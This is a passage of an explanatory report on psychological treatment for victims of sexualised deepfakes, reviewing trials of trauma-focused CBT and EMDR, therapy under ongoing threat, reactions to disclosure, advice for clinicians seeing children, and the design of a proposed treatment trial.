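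Cognitive therapy for PTSD, a type of trauma-focused CBT, usually takes about 12 weekly sessions. *Internet-delivered cognitive therapy for PTSD* describes the theory behind it, that people with PTSD feel they are in danger now. They may have drawn overly negative conclusions about the event or its consequences, and their memories of it keep intruding. They try to feel safer by watching for threats, avoiding reminders or going over the event repeatedly, but these habits stop them from finding out that their conclusions were wrong.

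The therapist helps the client question those conclusions and add facts to the memory that make it less threatening, according to *Effects of psychotherapies for posttraumatic stress disorder on sleep disturbances*. The client also learns to tell harmless reminders from the original event and gives up habits that keep the fear going. Ruth's worst memory might be of her colleague telling her about the video, when she felt sure the whole firm had watched it. If she later learned that only two people had, she and her therapist could add that fact to the memory. She might then sit through a meeting without searching people's faces for signs that they had seen the video.

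Other kinds of trauma-focused CBT put more weight on describing the memory aloud many times, or on examining beliefs such as "I brought this on myself".

In EMDR, the client holds the memory in mind for short periods while following the therapist's moving fingers or another signal that alternates between left and right. The client repeats this until the memory is less upsetting, then pairs the memory with a more helpful belief. This may work because following the signal takes up some of the attention needed to picture the memory, which makes it less vivid. Researchers disagree about how much the eye movements contribute. Neither EMDR nor cognitive therapy requires a client to look at the deepfake again.

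### Measured effects after sexual assault

*Psychosocial interventions for survivors of rape and sexual assault experienced during adulthood* (O'Doherty, Whelan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 36 randomised trials with 3,992 participants, only 27 of them men. In the trials that reported PTSD at the start, 94 per cent of participants probably had it. The table gives differences in PTSD symptoms, measured in standard deviations.

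| Comparison | Trials (people) | Difference in PTSD symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Any intervention against little or no treatment | 16 (1,130) | 0.83 lower |
| The same, without trials at high risk of bias | 10 (710) | 0.66 lower |
| CBT against little or no treatment | 6 (575) | 0.77 lower |
| Behavioural therapies against little or no treatment | 7 (233) | 1.85 lower |
| Low-intensity help against little or no treatment | 4 (322) | 0.26 higher (could be chance) |
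| Trauma-focused therapy against other therapy, just after treatment | 10 (727) | 0.18 lower (could be chance) |
| Trauma-focused therapy against other therapy, three months later | 8 (584) | 0.33 lower |

A difference of 0.83 is large. On a scale from 0 to 80 with a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be about 12 points. Roughly 80 per cent of treated people would score below the average untreated person. Depression fell by almost the same amount. But O'Doherty and colleagues have low certainty in these results because the trials varied widely and many had problems with randomisation or missing data.

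The reviewers class EMDR as a behavioural therapy, but only one of the seven trials behind the figure of 1.85 for that group tested it. The others tested treatments as different as neurofeedback and a relaxation video. The figure therefore does not measure the effect of EMDR, and the review gives no separate estimate for it.

Low-intensity help, including short videos and a computer programme, did not reduce PTSD symptoms, so a helpline should not treat an information page or video as a substitute for therapy.

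It is unclear how long the benefits last. Three months after treatment, the seven trials with usable data found almost no difference between people who had received help and those who had not. But most of those trials tested brief or low-intensity programmes. Many trials of longer therapies no longer had an untreated group to compare with by then, because people on the waiting list had started treatment.

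However, clients were 43 per cent more likely to drop out of trauma-focused therapy than out of other therapies, so if 20 in 100 would leave supportive counselling, about 29 in 100 would leave trauma-focused therapy. Another therapy is a reasonable choice for someone who cannot face going over the memory. It may also suit a victim who is pursuing a criminal case and worries that the police will obtain notes of what she told her therapist.

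A review by the research organisation RAND is consistent with these findings but adds little certainty. In *Psychological Harms and Treatment of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment in Adults*, Rollison, Hero and colleagues (2023) found that therapy produced medium to strong reductions in PTSD and depression among people assaulted in military settings, but they rated the quality of the evidence low or very low and called for more trials with an untreated group. They also found that some victims avoided care because they thought their experience was not serious enough. Deepfake victims who play down what happened to them may also avoid care.

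### Whether these results apply to deepfake victims

The best reason to expect similar benefits is that victims have similar symptoms. Mento, Praticò and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Violence in Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, list anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts, shame and social withdrawal among the effects of sharing intimate images without consent. Self-blame is common after both kinds of abuse, and cognitive therapy directly addresses it. A therapist who has treated self-blame after rape already has most of the skills needed to help a woman who blames herself for posting the photograph that someone altered.

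O'Doherty and colleagues' definition of sexual assault covers unwanted sexual contact and being forced to witness sexual acts, but does not mention images. Clinicians may also disagree about whether a deepfake victim can have PTSD, because the American diagnostic manual requires an event involving actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, and a fabricated video may not count as sexual violence. A service that admits only people with a PTSD diagnosis could therefore turn away a deepfake victim who has every symptom.

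The most serious objection is that a deepfake victim's abuse may not be over. In one of the assault trials, participants had to be at least three months past the trauma, and the researchers removed ten of 181 women because of new violence, changes in medication or a relapse into substance dependence. For a deepfake victim, a copy of the video appearing on another site might be equivalent to new violence. The trials are therefore least informative about victims whose images keep reappearing.

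Victims of reputational deepfakes resemble the participants in these trials even less, because the abuse they suffered was not sexual. Research on people living with threats may be more relevant to someone like Eric Eiswert, the school principal who needed police to guard his house.

### Therapy when the threat is real

Cognitive therapy treats constant watchfulness as one of the habits that keep PTSD going. But Flynn and colleagues found that deepfake victims were anxious because they expected further harm, and for some that expectation was realistic. A therapist who persuaded Ruth that her former partner would never post the video again might be wrong.

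Some specialists therefore want a different approach for people under continuing threat. *A critical review of the evolution and interrelation of traumatic stress disorders* argues that current trauma-focused treatments are "not fit for purpose" for them, and that they need help to judge real risks and plan for their safety. The National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, describes a worry that exposure to frightening memories and situations could dull people's responses to real danger.

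Trials suggest that therapy can help people who are still in danger. Yim, Lorenz and Salkovskis (2023), in *The Effectiveness and Feasibility of Psychological Interventions for Populations Under Ongoing Threat*, reviewed 15 trials with 1,867 participants. Twelve took place amid war, terrorism or community violence, and three involved women whose partners were abusing them. In most of the twelve, therapy reduced trauma symptoms by a moderate to large amount compared with a waiting list. An earlier review of 21 studies by Ennis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about CBT. Many of the trials were small or poorly controlled, partly because of the conditions researchers had to work in.

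In one trial, therapists used an adapted form of CBT to treat people in Thailand who had PTSD after terrorist attacks. The therapists acknowledged that another attack was possible and helped clients accept some risk in order to do everyday things, such as buying food at the market. Compared with supportive counselling, the adapted CBT had a large effect on PTSD symptoms after treatment and a moderate one three months later. Further attacks forced the researchers to stop recruiting early, which makes the size of the effect uncertain.

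The evidence from abusive relationships is closer to Ruth's situation but weaker. A small trial in Iran, with 45 women who lived with violent partners, tested narrative exposure therapy, in which women told their life stories, including the traumatic events. Therapists added a session on safety planning and asked about new violence before each exposure session. The therapy reduced symptoms of post-traumatic stress and depression slightly more than usual treatment did, and the benefit lasted for six months, but daily functioning improved no more than with usual treatment. The other two trials did not focus on traumatic stress.

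In *A Systematic Review on the Effects of Psychosocial Interventions*, Yim and Polymerou (2026) examined quality of life and daily functioning in 17 studies of people under threat. Therapies that revisited the trauma and therapies that focused on present problems both seemed to help, but no study compared them directly. Yim and Polymerou advise therapists to acknowledge real risks while helping clients separate past events from present dangers.

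Ruth and her therapist could follow that advice by sorting her fears by how realistic they are. The fear that the video will reappear is realistic, and they can plan for it by deciding who will search for copies and report them, and whom she will call. The fear that every stranger on the bus has seen it is probably exaggerated, and ordinary cognitive therapy can address it.

All this evidence concerns physical danger. Therapy may have an advantage when the threat is a reposted image, because the victim can give up her vigilance at less risk. Someone in a war zone who stops listening for explosions could die. A deepfake victim who stops searching for her name every night loses much less protection, because searching doesn't prevent anyone from posting, and a friend or helpline worker can do it for her. However, she can't escape the threat by moving, as some people in war zones can. It would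 be reasonable to offer adapted therapy to victims whose images are still circulating, and to tell them that nobody has tested it with people in their position.

### How other people's reactions relate to later symptoms

Recovery may also depend on how people react when a victim tells them. Thoresen, Blix and colleagues (2025), in *Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support*, surveyed 173 women in Norway who had experienced a sexual assault in the previous six months and had told at least one person. The table shows how many had received each reaction at least sometimes.

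| Reaction | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Reassured her that it was not her fault | 85.0% |
| Tried to take control of her decisions | 47.7% |
| Was so angry at the perpetrator that she had to calm them down | 40.5% |
| Told her to stop thinking about it | 35.4% |
| Told her she had been irresponsible or not cautious enough | 31.8% |

The researchers classed taking control, becoming excessively angry and telling the woman to stop thinking about the assault as "unsupportive acknowledgement", because the other person accepts that the assault happened but responds badly. Women who experienced these reactions more often had more post-traumatic stress. Each additional point on the five-point frequency scale was associated with symptoms 0.36 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. Women who felt well supported in general had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression.

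Thoresen and colleagues measured other people's reactions and the women's symptoms at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. A very distressed woman may alarm her family, who then try to take over. She may also remember clumsy remarks more clearly than a woman who is feeling better.

Studies that follow victims over time can help establish the order of events. *Post-traumatic Stress Disorder in Victims of Sexual Assault With Pre-assault Substance Consumption* describes a longitudinal study by Peter-Hagene and Ullman, who found that blame and disbelief partly explained why some kinds of assault led to more PTSD symptoms. Even longitudinal findings like this do not prove that the reactions caused the symptoms. A woman with a hostile family, for example, may have been more vulnerable before the assault and also more likely to be blamed after it.

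Findings on kind reactions are more mixed. According to *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences*, some studies link such reactions to fewer PTSD symptoms, while others find no effect on distress. One possible reason is that people give the most comfort to those suffering most, which would hide any benefit.

There is less evidence from image-based sexual abuse (IBSA). *Image-Based Sexual Abuse Associated Factors* summarises interviews with 27 Nigerian women. Some experienced guilt, depression and suicidal thoughts after someone distributed their intimate images. Others blamed all the women whose images had been released, and some of these women lost jobs or left school. The images were authentic, and the interviews cannot separate the effects of blame from those of exposure.

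Friends and relatives can believe a deepfake victim and ask what she wants without waiting for proof that their reactions affect her recovery. Doing so carries no risk, while blaming her may do harm. They should also be careful about taking over. A brother who reports the video to the police and confronts her former partner without asking her may leave her with even less control.

Researchers could fairly easily test how the reactions of friends and relatives affect victims' symptoms. A helpline could randomly select half of its clients, offer them a session to teach a friend or relative how to respond, and compare the two groups' symptoms some months later.

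### Advice for health workers who see children

Doctors and nurses may be the first adults to hear about a deepfake of a child. Tully, McLean and Rowse (2025), in *Technology‐Facilitated Sexual Abuse and Exploitation of Children Is Everyone's Problem*, advise them to ask about life online whenever they can, particularly when a child refuses school or has mood problems. Where possible, clinicians should see the child alone, explain the limits of confidentiality and say that the questions are routine. They should first ask what the child enjoys online, then whether anything there has upset or frightened them and whether it is still happening. Asking what children have encountered, rather than what they have done, sounds less accusatory.

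If a child discloses abuse, the health worker should stay calm, say clearly that they believe the child and avoid any suggestion of blame. The health worker should help the child tell a parent, and advise the parent beforehand not to threaten to take away the child's phone, because fear of losing it is one reason children keep quiet. The child should stop contact with the perpetrator and take screenshots of the perpetrator's messages. Health workers should check the local law before anyone copies a sexual image of a child, because making a copy can be an offence.

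This advice comes from a narrative review, in which experts summarise research without a systematic search. Some of the guidance on how to ask comes from a study in which young people helped set out good practice, and other parts draw on research into why children do not disclose abuse. Tully and colleagues cite no trial showing that children disclose more or recover better when health workers follow the advice. They mention deepfakes only briefly, saying that children recognisable in such images may experience the same trauma as other victims. The advice is sensible and carries little risk, but health workers who see a deepfake victim should also tell the victim that they believe the image is fake.

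### A trial that would test treatment

A first trial could test whether offering adapted trauma-focused CBT helps adult victims of sexualised deepfakes more than the practical help they get now. Researchers would admit people with symptoms above a set level, without requiring a PTSD diagnosis. They would also admit people whose images were still online, because nobody can predict how this group would respond to treatment.

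**Number of participants.** Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, or six points on the 80-point scale described above. This is about half the effect found after sexual assault, which allows for therapy working less well with deepfake victims. They accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size. These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the size of each group:

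2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.4² = 98

If 30 per cent of participants drop out, each group must start with 140 people for 98 to remain (98 ÷ 0.7), or 280 in total. Recruiting extra people doesn't prevent bias, because the treatment will look better than it is if the most distressed clients leave the therapy group. The researchers should therefore keep surveying people who stop attending and count them in their assigned group.

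Recruiting 280 participants for an adult trial through the Revenge Porn Helpline alone would take more than four years, even if every client agreed, because it handled only 63 cases involving synthetic images in 2025. South Korea's national centre supported 1,616 victims of synthetic or edited images that year. About one in six would be enough, though many were too young for an adult trial. Several countries could also recruit together. Thoresen and colleagues' project is a useful model. It enrolled 519 people in about 16 months through sexual assault centres and social media advertisements, reached people who had not sought medical help, and let participants choose between an online questionnaire and a phone interview. Deepfake victims may be wary of a stranger's link, so an invitation from a service they trust would probably work better than an advertisement alone.

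**Comparison group.** Everyone would get help removing images and planning for their safety. A computer would randomly assign half to 12 weekly therapy sessions as well. The other half would get regular phone calls from a caseworker and be offered the same therapy after six months. Anyone who became suicidal would receive treatment immediately. Six months is a long time to wait, but a shorter delay would again leave no way to tell whether the benefit lasts.

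This comparison would show whether offering therapy helps, but not whether the trauma-focused part makes the difference, because clients might improve from spending 12 hours with a kind professional. Supportive counselling of the same length would be a stricter comparison, but the difference between groups would probably be smaller. If it were 0.33, as in the assault trials at three months, each group would need about 144 people, or 206 after allowing for dropout.

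**What to measure.** The main outcome would be PTSD symptoms at six months, assessed by an interviewer who does not know which group the participant is in. Researchers should also measure depression, work, friendships and internet use. A standard PTSD scale may count staying off social media as a symptom even when it is a reasonable precaution. *Development and validation of the Continuous Traumatic Stress Response scale (CTSR)* makes the same point about avoidance among people exposed to security threats, and offers a scale that covers exhaustion, betrayal and helplessness. Its developers tested the scale with people facing armed attacks, so researchers would have to check that it works with deepfake victims.

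The abuse itself is also hard to measure. *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse* found that only six of 30 measures of image-based sexual abuse had been validated. At a minimum, the trial should record whether the images were still online, who had seen them and when any copies reappeared. A caseworker should search for the images so that victims do not have to see them again to take part. Researchers should also ask both groups about suicide attempts, worsening symptoms and other harms. Only seven of the 23 assault trials with an untreated or minimally treated group reported on such harms.

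Victims whose images reappeared during the trial would stay in it. The researchers could then compare how much therapy helped them with how much it helped the other participants, but a sample of 280 would allow only a rough comparison. To detect a difference of 0.4 between the effects in two equally large groups, the researchers would need about four times as many participants.
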